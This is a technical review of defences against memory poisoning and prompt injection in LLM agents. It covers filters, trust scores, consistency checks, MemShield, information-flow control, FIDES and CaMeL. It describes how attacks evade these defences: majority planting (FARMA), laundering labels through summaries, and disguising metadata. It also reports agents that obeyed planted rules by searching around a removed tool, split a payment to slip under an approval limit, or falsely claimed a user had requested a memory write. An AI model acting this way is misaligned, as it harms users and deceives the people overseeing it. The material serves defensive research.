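Source and session limits avoid the problem of split and dormant text because they do not depend on an entry's content. A harmless-looking fragment from an email stays out of memory along with the rest of the email. But these limits would not have stopped every case in the benchmark, because in 481 of the 1,227 cases the false text arrives in a user's message, which the source limit would let the agent save.

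### Filters in ordinary use, and approval by the user

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured how such filters affect an agent when there are no attacks. It tested an agent with Mem0 on five long conversations from LoCoMo, a collection of invented dialogues. A language model that screened each message blocked the same three messages in each of three runs, or 9 of 2,250 in total. This screening added 1.5% to token use. The agent answered later questions no less accurately, although the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. A filter for eight suspicious phrases blocked nothing.

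The study also found no measurable loss of accuracy from a source rule, but only because the rule never applied. The conversations don't record where a message came from, so the harness treated every message as the user's. Accuracy in one conversation still differed by 9 percentage points from the run without a defence. That difference was random variation, so losses as small as those reported for AM-Sentry could be partly random too. The low rate of false blocks may also not hold for an office assistant, because new payment details and requests to change a procedure are rare in chats between friends but occur in business email.

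*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes that the harness keep new memories from outside content as untrusted candidates until a controlled step promotes them to trusted memory. Trusted entries have a fixed structure and little authority, so a preferred meeting time might fit but a paragraph of advice on handling clients would not. The paper presents this loss of flexibility as an acceptable trade-off for security.

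The controlled step could be asking the user to approve the entry, although how well users would judge such entries is untested. Unlike a filter, a user may know that Dana hasn't changed her address, or can call her to check. Asking about every entry would probably teach users to click "yes" without reading. A harness could instead automatically save what the user types and ask only about text from emails, web pages and the assistant's replies. After reading email, the assistant could then still save the garden plant it recommended and the budget the user mentioned, and only the plant would need approval. With an explicit list, the harness can't tell whose words the model is saving, so it would have to ask about every entry once the assistant had opened the inbox.

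## Checks on memories when they are read

A memory entry can look harmless when the harness saves it and do damage only when a later request retrieves it. A filter on writing has little evidence about whether "Invoices now go to the new billing address" is true. Once the user asks the assistant to send an invoice, a check on reading can detect that the entry would send it to an address the user has never written to. Such a check also applies to entries saved before the developer added any defence, or through a route that the limits on writing don't cover.

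The harness has to repeat a read-time check every time it retrieves a memory entry. Bhowmik points out that only the short text extracted by the memory system is available at that point, whereas a filter applied when the memory is written can examine the whole message and who wrote it.

Bhowmik measured how such a check affects token use and accuracy when no attack is under way. For each question, the harness retrieved the ten most similar memories and sent each one separately to a language model, with a warning that some might be planted. The model dropped 2.2% of the memories, and because each question draws on ten, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. A blind audit of 50 dropped memories found only two whose content gave a reason to drop them. The check added 3.0% to token use, twice as much as the filter on writing, and had no detectable effect on accuracy (+0.6 percentage points, with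 a 95% interval from −2.6 to +3.8). One likely reason is that most questions still had at least nine memories to draw on.

The main advantage of checking memories when they are read is that each one can be compared with the user's request. AM-Sentry's retrieval screen does this, but Bhowmik's check didn't show the model the user's question.

### Trust scores that fade with age

Sunil and colleagues gave each memory in their medical agent a trust score between 0 and 1. A guard model first rates whether the agent's code is safe and fits the question, and whether the answer is correct. Further checks, such as a search for phrases that redirect one patient's records to another, then adjust the score. The harness saves only entries with a high enough score. When the agent reads its memory, the harness lowers the score of older entries, leaves out any below a threshold, and ranks the rest by trust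 and similarity to the question.

The fading is meant to make a planted entry gradually lose its influence, but true entries fade in the same way. If trust halved every 90 days, an entry saved at 0.9 would fall below a threshold of 0.5 after 76 days, whether it was false or correctly recorded the user's allergy to penicillin. A planted entry saved at 1.0 would last 90 days, while a true one saved at 0.8 would last only 61.

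The researchers ran 101 attack queries against the defended agent, once with GPT-4o-mini and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each run, the same model served as agent and guard. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate memories reached the scoring stage. None scored above 0.4, and the system rejected all of them, including harmless ones, so the agent gained no new memories. With Gemini, the system saved 82 of 151 candidates, each with a perfect score of 1.0, and 54 of those saved were the attacker's.

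Sunil and colleagues conclude that developers need to calibrate the threshold carefully. A lower threshold could have let GPT-4o-mini save at least one entry. With Gemini, no threshold could have separated the 54 malicious entries from the 28 harmless ones, because all had the same score. The score reflected the guard's confidence, which was high for well-phrased attacks, rather than the safety of the entry.

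Neither run shows whether the fading helps. The first left nothing in memory to read, and in the second, a simulated filter with a threshold of 0.5 kept all 82 entries. The scores also depended partly on comparing the agent's answers with the correct answers in the dataset, which an agent in a hospital would not have.

### Agreement among related memories

*A-MemGuard*, a framework that Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares memories with one another instead of scoring each one alone. The model reasons separately from each retrieved memory. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), a paper on repairing poisoned memories, the harness then scores how far each line of reasoning diverges from the others and discards the memories behind the outliers. It also turns each outlying line into a "lesson", which it stores separately and gives to the agent before later actions.

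Wei and colleagues' method compares the actions that retrieved memories lead to and discards a memory that disagrees with the rest. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send an invoice, and seven of the eight retrieved memories lead to the usual accountant while one leads to an unfamiliar address. The harness discards the odd one, even though nothing in its wording is suspicious, and stores a lesson against repeating the mistake. Wei and colleagues report that the method cuts attack success by over 95% with minimal loss of utility. A 95% cut would reduce a success rate of 80% to 4%.

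The extra work recurs with every request. *MEMSAD* (2026) notes that the work in A-MemGuard's comparison grows with the number of entries retrieved. With eight memories, the model has to produce eight lines of reasoning before it can start on the task. *MEMSAD* proposes a filter that checks entries as they are written, which takes about two milliseconds per entry.

Checking whether memories agree also requires more than one record. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, adapted A-MemGuard to its agents and had to skip the comparison whenever the input was a single record. A new client or project may have only one entry, so the check would give no protection there.

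A check could also wrongly reject a genuine correction. If Dana changes her address, the new entry conflicts with several old ones, just as an attacker's would. Mem0's current algorithm makes this more likely because it keeps outdated entries. If the test tasks contain few changes of fact, the average loss of utility could be small even if the check rejects genuine corrections.

### When the planted entries are the majority

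An attacker who knows that the harness trusts the majority of records can try to add enough false ones to form that majority. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) presents such an attack, FARMA, against agents that store records of their own past decisions. The attacker first adds three false records of a completed safety check, such as validating patient data before an import. The attacker then adds more records that cite the earlier ones as precedent, each with a higher count than the last.

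Repeating false records makes them more likely to be retrieved and makes them look like established practice. It also makes the agreement check favour them over true records. If the harness retrieves eight entries and five are false, the three true ones are the outliers. A-MemGuard could then discard the true entries and store a lesson against the correct reasoning, and that lesson would remain in memory after the request ends.

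Karamchandani and colleagues tested the attack on three kinds of agent with three models. It succeeded up to 100% of the time against undefended agents, and they report that it also defeats A-MemGuard. The figure of over 95% therefore doesn't apply when an attacker can plant enough entries.

FARMA assumes an attacker who can write to the memory store repeatedly and label false records as the agent's own verified work, which a stranger sending one email can't do. But outnumbering the true entries may require less access, since MINJA got agents to write a series of similar records through ordinary queries. It is also easiest when there are few true entries.

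The researchers' own defence, SENTINEL, acts mainly when the agent writes an entry to memory, checking it for structural signs of forgery. It reduced attack success to as low as zero, with no false alarms on 326 harmless records. The researchers left testing against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence for future work.

### MemShield's three tiers

*MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) looks for signs of repeated planting by an attacker in memories with many writers. It assumes that at least two of the retrieved entries are planted. Such entries tend to come from the same account, at about the same time and in the same context. The harness records a writer, a time and a context tag with every entry, so it can look for these patterns without reading the text.

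The first tier calculates three numbers for each batch of retrieved entries:

- the share of pairs written within a set interval of each other
- 1 minus the number of different writers divided by the number of entries
- the share of entries that carry the most common context tag

In the researchers' example, a user asks whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich. The harness retrieves four entries, three of which one writer planted within four seconds in a single session. Three of the six pairs of entries are close in time (0.50), two writers produced the four entries (0.50), and three entries share a tag (0.75). A weighted formula combines these values into a score of 0.91. The harness flags the batch without calling a model because the score exceeds the threshold of 0.78, which the researchers set so that 95% of clean batches fall below it.

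If a batch passes the first tier, the second tier has a language model read each entry and estimate the probability that it is malicious. The harness flags the batch if the highest probability exceeds another threshold. The third tier accepts everything else.

### How conformal calibration limits false alarms

Models differ in how readily they classify text as malicious, so a fixed threshold for the second tier would be too strict for some and too lenient for others. Deshmukh and colleagues set the threshold by split-conformal calibration, a statistical method that needs only a sample of clean batches. They run the judge on *N* clean batches, sort the scores and choose a threshold near the highest.

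Suppose there are 30 such batches and the threshold is the second-highest score. If a new clean batch comes from the same source as the other 30, its score is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 2 in 31, or 6.5%. The general bound that the researchers give is

α + 1/(*N* + 1)

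where α is the target rate. With α = 0.05 and *N* = 30, this comes to 8.2%.

The reasoning holds for any model, good or bad. Its main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the new batch and the calibration batches were equally likely to arrive in any order. A user who starts a new job may break this assumption, because the agent's memories no longer resemble those in the calibration batches. If planted entries got into those batches, they could raise the threshold and let later attacks through. The bound is also an average over possible sets of calibration batches, so one unlucky set can produce more false alarms than the bound states.

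A low false-alarm rate also doesn't show how many attacks the judge misses. Mistral 7B gave many clean entries a probability close to 1, which pushed the threshold to 1.0. No score can exceed 1.0, so the judge raised no false alarms but also caught no attacks. The tests covered four models, three retrieval systems, four datasets and two main attacks.

| Model | Attacks caught by the judge alone | Attacks caught by MemShield | Clean batches MemShield flagged |
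|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 99% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 99% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56% | 99% | 9.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 99% | 6.4% |

Deshmukh and Das write in the *MemShield* abstract that their results are within the 8.2% bound, but the average false-alarm rate in the table is 9.6%. This doesn't contradict the mathematics, because the bound covers only the judge. The metadata check is also set to flag about 5% of clean batches, so the two together could flag up to about 13%. If the harness discarded every flagged batch, roughly one ordinary request in ten would lose all its memories.

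The metadata check alone also caught 99% of the attacks, so in these tests the judge added little apart from false alarms. MemShield made 67.8% fewer judge calls than a system that judges every entry, mostly because two-thirds of the test batches were poisoned and the metadata check flagged nearly all of those before they reached the judge. A clean batch passes that check about 95% of the time, and every entry in it then goes to the judge, so the saving would shrink to about 5% when attacks are rare.

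Attackers can also disguise the metadata. MemShield caught 73% of attacks that used several accounts, 87% of those spread out over time and 47% of those that disguised writer, time and context together. Detection is harder still in a personal assistant, where all memories may carry the same user's name and a user planning a holiday may dictate ten facts in five minutes. Calibrating MemShield on such data would keep false alarms down but make it worse at distinguishing attacks. MemShield does not cover single planted entries, such as the one from a malicious email in the tests by Piet and colleagues.

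### Six defences against one planted rule

Leong compared defences applied at different stages between the agent reading a planted document and sending an email. As in the tests already described, the agent saves a false compliance rule from the document and, after two harmless sessions, drafts an email, which it would copy to the attacker if it followed the rule. The rates below come from 40 attacked runs per model under each condition. The last column excludes two models whose undefended results Leong could not reproduce.

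| Defence | Attack success, nine models | Attack success, seven models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Relevance filter on the user's request | 88.9% | 100% |
| Injection filter on the user's request | 88.9% | 100% |
| The same injection filter on retrieved documents | 88.9% | 100% |
| Small language model judging retrieved documents | 88.9% | 100% |
| Stricter system prompt | 77.8% | 100% |
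| Recall tool removed | 11.1% | 0% |

The filters on the user's request could not catch the rule, because it arrived in a document and the request was harmless. The filters on retrieved documents did check the rule, but they let it through every time. One was a classifier built from only 60 examples, and the other was a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A 7-billion-parameter model also failed to flag the document in 120 decisions.

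Three larger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each flagged the document in all 50 presentations and flagged none of ten harmless compliance documents. Each model judged the same text every time and worked outside any agent, so these results don't show how well it would detect other attacks. They do show that the small filters failed because they were weak, not because they were in the wrong place.

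None of these filters examined the memory itself when the agent recalled it. In another experiment, Leong prefixed each recalled memory with a label saying that nobody had validated it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini each still emailed the attacker in all 50 runs. An explicit instruction not to act on email rules from memory stopped GPT-5.1 every time but never stopped GPT-4.1-mini.

Changing the memory's content worked better. With a filter called Runtime Adaptive Tool-Gating, the harness removes from a recalled memory any instruction about where to send email and any email address that isn't in the user's current message. On the three models for which Leong considers the result valid, attack success fell from 100% to zero, and the agent could still recall the rest of the entry. However, if the user writes "email Dana" without giving an address, the filter also removes Dana's address from the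 assistant's own notes. It matches text patterns, so Leong expects that an attacker could evade it by encoding the address.

### Removing the recall tool

The most effective of the six defences removes the tool that reads a memory's content but keeps the tool that lists the names of stored entries. With this defence, attack success was zero on eight of the nine models. Without the reading tool, two of those eight invented a routing rule and sent the email to made-up addresses. This would be an error in ordinary work, and Leong calls it incidental safety because the invented addresses only happened not to be the attacker's.

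Removing the recall tool raised attack success on the ninth model, QwQ-32B, from zero to 100%. Without a defence, the model had recalled the rule, drafted the email to the attacker and then declined to send it. After the tool was removed, it searched the document collection, found the original rule and obeyed it. This increase came from a single session of the software running the model and didn't recur, but other models also found the rule in the documents and obeyed it. Mistral Large 3 emailed the attacker in 39 of 40 runs without the tool, gpt-oss-120b in 22 and GLM-5 in 13. Mistral Large 3 read the name of the stored rule in the list and searched the documents for it.

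Leong then removed tools in different combinations. When GPT-5.1 lacked only the recall tool in the final session, it emailed the attacker in 74 of 99 runs, after searching the documents in all 74. When it also lacked document search, it emailed the attacker in none of 285 runs. It also sent no such email in 210 runs where the recall tool was available but returned nothing. An empty result thus seems safer than a missing tool, because the model had no reason to look elsewhere. Leong collected these runs before fixing the bug in the memory tool, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the results consistently show that a defence has to cover every route to the same text.

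In the May version of *Defense Effectiveness Across Architectural Layers*, Leong claimed that removing recall "imposes zero utility cost in the absence of attack", because agents attempted the ordinary task in 100% of runs. That task was drafting within a single session and needed no memory, so the test couldn't have detected a loss. In the October version, Leong withdrew the general claim and acknowledged not having measured tasks that need recall.

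Even in the attacked runs, some tasks went unfinished. Without the recall tool, Qwen-2.5-72B never attempted the user's email in 40 final sessions. It stopped after reading an instruction in the list of entries to call a tool that no longer existed. Qwen-2.5-14B failed to finish an unrelated calendar task in all 40 of its runs.

The tests by Piet and colleagues, which were meant to exercise memory, give a better idea of how many tasks fail when memory is removed. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed an average of 18% of tasks without memory, compared with 74% to 99% with it. A user who rarely refers to earlier sessions would lose less, but for an assistant whose purpose is to remember, removing recall prevents the attack largely by removing the assistant's main function.

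### Memories linked to their evidence

An agent's own mistakes can also make its memory harmful. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, examined 355 runs in which an agent with memory failed a task it had solved three times without memory. A language model judge attributed 52% of these failures to a memory the agent had followed. Most often the memory was wrong. In other cases it was valid but didn't fit the task, or the agent misused it.

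Such errors arise because the agent learns from past runs labelled only as successes or failures, so it has to guess which of many actions made the difference. One stored lesson, for example, was that a household task was complete once an object stood beside a lit lamp. The record of the run behind this lesson contradicted it, but a conventional memory would have kept only the lesson.

WikiTrace keeps the complete record of each run as well as the lessons drawn from it. After each run, a model writes up to three short lessons and a summary of why the run succeeded or failed, and the harness links these to the record. On a new task, the agent receives all the lessons. Its prompt includes an instruction to open the linked evidence when a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed run, or when an action fails.

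Lee and colleagues tested this on eight sets of tasks, including simulated household work, customer service and everyday apps. The table compares WikiTrace with the same agent without memory and with an agent that had the same lessons but no evidence. The last column covers only tasks that the agent usually solves without memory.

| Memory | Average score | Usually solved tasks that failed |
|---|---|---|
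| None | 79.5 | 9.7% |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons linked to evidence | 90.2 | 4.5% |

Running the agent again without memory gave the 9.7%, since its behaviour varies from run to run. WikiTrace cost 1.17 times as much per task as the lessons alone, so unlike the other checks made when memories are read, it raised the share of completed tasks at a modest extra cost.

Opening the evidence explains only part of the gain. Even in runs where the agent never opened a record, WikiTrace beat the lessons alone by 0.6 to 12.4 points. The agent reported using fewer lessons in those runs, so the instruction to question them may have helped by itself. Every lesson goes into the first message, so the message grows with the memory, which limits how large the memory can get.

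*MemGuard* (2026), which is unrelated to A-MemGuard, addresses the same kind of mistake by storing a verifier's judgement with each memory. The harness uses these judgements to rank doubtful memories lower and retire outdated ones. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, the system completed 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points more tasks than the strongest earlier memory method in the comparison.

Lee and colleagues tested honest errors, not attacks. A link to the source could help against an attacker if it showed the agent that a supposed user preference came from a stranger's email. But it would also bring the attacker's full text back into the context. When the models in Leong's tests went back to the original document, they found the false rule in official-looking language and followed it.

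## Blocking actions after an agent has read untrusted content

If an agent has read and believed a false rule, a harness can still block the email the agent would send because of it. To do this without judging what a text means, the harness has to track whether the agent has read anything an outsider could have written.

This approach is called information-flow control. The harness labels data by origin, copies the labels to whatever the agent derives from that data, and restricts what the agent may do after reading it. Piet and colleagues tested a version with two labels on their email assistant. Every session and every memory entry is either clean or marked, and the harness follows four rules:

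- A session starts clean. It becomes marked when the assistant calls a tool that reads the inbox, or when the harness retrieves a marked memory.
- A marked session stays marked until it ends.
- Every new memory entry gets the label that the session has at that moment.
- In a marked session, the harness blocks every tool that sends, replies to or forwards email.

Suppose a stranger's email contains an instruction to send the user's tax questions to an outside address. The user asks the assistant to read out new messages. Calling the inbox tool marks the session, so the copy of the email saved to memory is marked too. Weeks later, the user opens a new, unmarked session and asks which expenses are deductible, mentioning an employer and a salary. The harness retrieves the planted text because it resembles the question, and this marks the new session. The model follows the planted instruction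 and requests an email to the stranger. The harness blocks the email and returns a fixed error message, but the assistant can still answer the tax question.

The policy would also stop the assistant from obeying an email that told it to forward something on Monday, because the inbox tool had already marked that session. The rule against saving anything after reading untrusted content would not stop this attack, because the attack doesn't need memory.

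### What the guarantee depends on

Piet and colleagues prove by contradiction that the delayed attack can't succeed. If the harness allowed the email to the stranger, the second session must have been unmarked. But the inbox tool had marked the first session before the planted text entered memory, so the memory entry was marked too, and retrieving it marked the second session. The proof doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, so a more persuasive email wouldn't help the attacker, but it does rely on three premises about the harness.

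First, every tool that can return an outsider's text must mark the session as having read untrusted content. The assistant's reply tool retrieves an existing email before answering it, but the policy treats the tool only as a sending tool. If the tool's result included the original message, a stranger's text would enter the session without marking it. The prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons wouldn't mark the session either, because they arrive as the user's own words.

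Second, the memory system must preserve labels when it stores and merges notes. Suppose it merges a note about Dana's new address, marked untrusted, with an older, clean note about Dana. If the merged note keeps the older label, a false address will be labelled clean. Entries stored before the developer introduced labels are also a risk. They have no label, and a harness that treated them as clean would trust anything an attacker had already planted.

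Third, the policy must cover every route data can take out of the system. The email assistant could send data out only through its sending tools, but a developer might add a web search, and the model could then put the user's salary into a query. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, point out that even a search of the public web can have effects that outsiders observe, such as a change in a website's visitor statistics.

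Even if all three premises hold, the proof covers only outgoing messages. A planted memory could still lead the assistant to give the user bad tax advice.

### The tasks it blocks

No attack succeeded under this policy on either model with any memory design, even though the researchers developed new emails to get around it. However, mean benign utility fell sharply.

| Memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no defence | Gemini 3.1 Pro, policy | GPT-5-mini, no defence | GPT-5-mini, policy |
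|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | 74% | 51% | 62% | 40% |
| Mem0 | 94% | 65% | 80% | 54% |
| RAG | 99% | 71% | 99% | 71% |
| Sliding window | 86% | 57% | 84% | 58% |

With Gemini and RAG, the harmonic mean fell from 99% to 0%, because two of the seven task types failed every time. In one, the user dictates a reply to an email, such as "Sounds good, see you at 4pm". The stranger has no influence on those words, but the assistant has opened the inbox to find the message, so the harness blocks the reply. In the other, the reply uses information from an earlier session in which the assistant read the inbox.

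A third type of task also involves reading an email and replying to it, but the reply uses information from an earlier session in which the assistant didn't use the inbox. The researchers expected the policy to block these replies too, but with RAG the assistant completed all of them. The paper doesn't explain why. The assistant may have used the reply tool without first calling a tool that marks the session. If the harness had blocked these replies as expected, mean utility with Gemini and RAG would have been 56% instead of 71%.

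With Gemini and RAG, the agent also completed 71% of tasks under the rule against saving anything after reading untrusted content, but this rule blocks memories instead of replies. With the three invented user profiles, the agent would complete 90% of requests for the recall-focused user, 84% for the balanced one and 72% for the email-heavy one under the blocking policy. Each figure is within about two points of the result under the other rule.

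The losses could grow over time because marks spread. A session that retrieves one marked note becomes marked, and so does everything saved in it afterwards. With an explicit list, which the harness supplies in full at every message, a single marked entry would stop the assistant from sending any email until someone removed that entry.

### Laundering

An attacker can try to remove a label by getting the agent to restate the text until it appears to come from a trusted source, which is called laundering. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives the example of a web page with advice to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent saves the advice in its own words, and weeks later the note looks like the agent's own conclusion.

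A summary can easily hide that text came from an untrusted source. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) tested six open models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Depending on the model, 96% to 100% of the summaries made outside text look like the user's own history, even where few attacks later succeeded. Filters that relied on wording then had no stable setting, and either let attacks through or rejected legitimate actions.

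Louck describes two further methods. An attacker can feed text to a trusted tool, which returns it as its own output, or plant several memory entries that confirm one another. FARMA used the second method to defeat a check for agreement among memories.

Louck ranks labels, from lowest to highest, as untrusted, agent and trusted, and writes *D*(*x*) for the label that a defence *D* gives to a memory *x*. The defence is malleable if some series of laundering steps τ can raise a memory's label without consent from the user or a trusted source, so that *D*(τ(*x*)) > *D*(*x*). It is non-malleable if *D*(τ(*x*)) ≤ *D*(*x*) for every memory and every series of laundering steps without such consent.

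The policy that Piet and colleagues tested resists laundering by summary, because an entry's label comes from the session and not from its wording. Louck's own design, TMA-NM, labels each entry by the channel through which it arrived. Anything the agent derives from untrusted text is untrusted too, and so is the output of any tool that received untrusted input. Unlike the two-label policy, TMA-NM doesn't block a whole session. Before a consequential action such as a payment, the harness looks at the value that matters most, here the payee, and allows the payment in only three cases:

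- No untrusted memory led the agent to that payee.
- At least two independent trusted sources confirm the payee.
- The user approves this particular payment.

Two sources count as independent only if they have separate operators and don't draw on the same data. An internal supplier register and a confirmation from the bank would qualify, but two services from one vendor wouldn't.

Louck compared TMA-NM with simpler rules on eight models.

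| When the harness allows an action | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 84% | 68% |
| If the memory behind it looks harmless | 0% | 68% |
| If no recorded link leads to an untrusted source | 0% | 47% |
| Under TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

TMA-NM also stopped every attempt in a reproduction of the attack that Piet and colleagues studied. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 78% of the time. In a test, the labels survived Mem0's rewriting because the harness kept them in a separate record.

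Louck reports full utility only for legitimate actions that two trusted sources had confirmed. Without such confirmation, every legitimate action based on untrusted text needed the user's approval. In a separate test, task completion fell from 96% to 77% when Louck turned off confirmation by trusted sources. It is unknown how often two independent sources exist for an everyday action. Two registers may list a supplier's bank details, but probably none lists a new client's email address.

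The mathematical guarantee also depends on the harness labelling each entry correctly when it arrives. Louck used a program to check all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions, then extended the result to larger systems with an argument worked out partly by hand. In tests where an attacker controlled two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded.

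The narrower block also depends on the harness working out which memory a payee came from. Some of Louck's tests did this by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. Marking the whole session avoids this problem but blocks more tasks.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planning model

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues proposed in 2025, is designed to let agents complete some of the tasks that blocking would prevent, by keeping untrusted text out of the model's context. When a tool returns untrusted text, the harness stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the harness fills in the contents. If the user asks for their three latest emails to be sent to a colleague on Slack, the model can arrange this without reading the emails.

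To summarise the emails, the model sends the variable to a second model that has no tools, and the harness stores the summary in another variable. A malicious email could still spoil the summary, for example by making the second model leave it empty, but it couldn't change the recipient. Some tasks depend on an email's contents, such as creating a calendar event only if someone has asked for a meeting. For these, the planning model can get a yes or no from the second model. That answer is unlikely to carry an attacker's instruction, so a developer can allow the agent to act on it.

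FIDES also tracks who may read each piece of data. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may receive a text based on both. To track trust, FIDES combines the lists of possible authors instead. If the same two groups could have written the documents, any of the four people could have influenced the combined text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. They compared it with an agent that used labels and blocking but no variables.

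| Tasks | No defence | Labels and blocking | FIDES with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| *Mean of the four* | 84% | 42% | 50% |

FIDES recovered 8 of the 42 percentage points of task completion lost to blocking. Most of the remaining shortfall arose because GPT-4o often confused variables or made unnecessary calls. Even with blocking switched off, FIDES completed only 61% of tasks. These errors also explain the travel results. Many travel tools were allowed in marked sessions, so blocking didn't lower the simpler agent's completion rate there, while FIDES still had to handle variables. With o1, a model that reasons before it answers, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, and its average lead over the simpler agent doubled to 16 points. Newer models may therefore close much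 of the gap, but not all of it, because some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

With FIDES and blocking, none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded, compared with 152 without a defence. However, the researchers labelled a field as untrusted only if one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the test assumed that the labels were complete. FIDES also doesn't prevent an observer from learning something from the agent's choice and order of tool calls.

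CaMeL, another proposal from 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and a second model without tools processes the untrusted data. An interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, with task performance that the paper calls comparable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several cooperating agents and describes the loss of utility as comparatively modest and likely to shrink as models get better at planning. These descriptions aren't precise enough to show whether CaMeL loses fewer tasks than FIDES. Because the plan is written before any untrusted data is read, it also can't include steps that appear only in that data, so a request like "do whatever Dana's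 email asks" remains difficult.

CaMeL and FIDES don't solve the memory problem unless the labels are stored along with the memories. In Louck's benchmark, a simplified rule modelled on the two systems stopped no attacks because it treated everything in memory as clean. The result is therefore little evidence of how either system would perform with labelled memories. *SPA* (2026) proposes a design for agents that persist between requests, in which the agent plans before it reads untrusted data.

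*APPA* (2026) argues that labels which can only get stricter eventually leave an agent unable to act, so it gives the agent ways to recover and continue after a block instead of simply refusing the action. Across its tests, agents completed 64% to 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs with the defence. The tasks differed from AgentDojo's, so this range can't be compared directly with FIDES's 50%.

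Dividing tools between agents may also help. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) calculates, without running any language model, that unnecessary losses grow with the number of tool calls in a task. Giving sensitive tools only to particular agents reduced these losses. For example, one agent could read the inbox and another could send mail.

Hiding data also costs money. *SPIDES* (2026), which applies the idea to agents that use a web browser, estimates a cost of $0.37 to $1.42 per task depending on the model, about twice the $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence. The agents also requested hidden values one to three times per task on average, so they often needed the text the harness was hiding.

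### Asking the user

The usual exception to a block is user approval. In the tests by Piet and colleagues, two task types failed completely, and approval could have allowed both to succeed. These types make up 9% of requests for the recall-focused user, 16% for the balanced user and 27% for the email-heavy user. An email-heavy user who made 20 requests a day would have to approve about five emails.

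*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports similar results on a wider set of tasks. Agents working on ordinary AgentDojo tasks asked for approval 0.75 times per task on average, with a range of 0.3 to 1.6 across the four areas, and completed all 97 tasks. The approvers were simulated, so the result shows how often a person would be interrupted but not how carefully they would read a request after handling several others that day.

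The evidence on real users is less encouraging. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 agent incident reports and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, in some cases because the user had switched off all prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by showing a command without its effect on their files. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggested that repeated approval can come from fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust in the agent.

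Reducing the number of prompts doesn't necessarily make users more careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants write their own rules for when an agent should ask. They saw fewer prompts for actions that went beyond the task, but approved more of them. Users had approved 133 of the 148 such actions that the agent carried out. Most of their rules (114 of 140) told the agent to ask, so they decided nothing in advance.

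Approval should work best against the attack that Piet and colleagues studied, because a user who has asked for tax advice has no reason to expect an outgoing email. It is weaker when the user asked for an email and the attacker changed only the address. The approval prompt would then need to show the full address and where it came from. Approval must also apply to exactly what the user saw. Under TMA-NM, an approval works once and covers a specific tool, recipient and amount, so the agent can't change the recipient afterwards.

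Two attacks in *Approve What, Exactly?* succeeded under every form of approval because the policy did not require approval for them. In one, the agent split a large payment into smaller ones, each below the limit that triggered an approval request. Adding a limit on the total stopped this attack completely. In the other, the agent wrote something to memory and claimed that the user had requested it. The harness relied on the agent's account of where the request came from, but a label based on the session would have made that account unnecessary.

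## Limits on tool calls and turns

A rule that judges each action separately can miss harm that comes from the number of actions, as when an agent split one large payment into several small ones. This can happen even without an attacker. An email assistant asked about a message that was never sent may search the inbox hundreds of times, though each search is harmless by itself. A cap limits such repetition by having the harness refuse the next call or end the run after a set number of calls or turns. Because the harness only counts, a persuasive email can't raise the limit, but the cap also stops long tasks that are going well if they reach it.

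### Five kinds of cap

Developers use five caps that count different things, and each lets through something that another would stop.

| Cap | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per turn | One response that requests 200 searches at once | One search per turn, without end |
| Turns per task | A loop that never finishes | One turn with 200 searches |
| Calls per tool | A fourth outgoing email when the limit is three | Endless use of other tools |
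| Tokens or money per task | Any run that becomes expensive | A cheap run that sends 50 emails |
| Repeated identical calls | The same search, word for word | The same search with slightly different wording |

The cap on identical calls needs exceptions, because an agent waiting for a file to upload has good reason to repeat the same check.

Turns are a reasonable guide to cost when the agent and the model stay the same. In coding agents, the number of turns accounts for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a run's cost, and the size of the tool results accounts for 4%, according to *TurnCost* (2026). If a developer sets two caps, agents may never reach one of them. *CodeClash* (2025), a coding tournament between models, allowed each agent 30 turns and $1 per round. The agents almost never reached the $1 limit, but some models often used all 30 turns.

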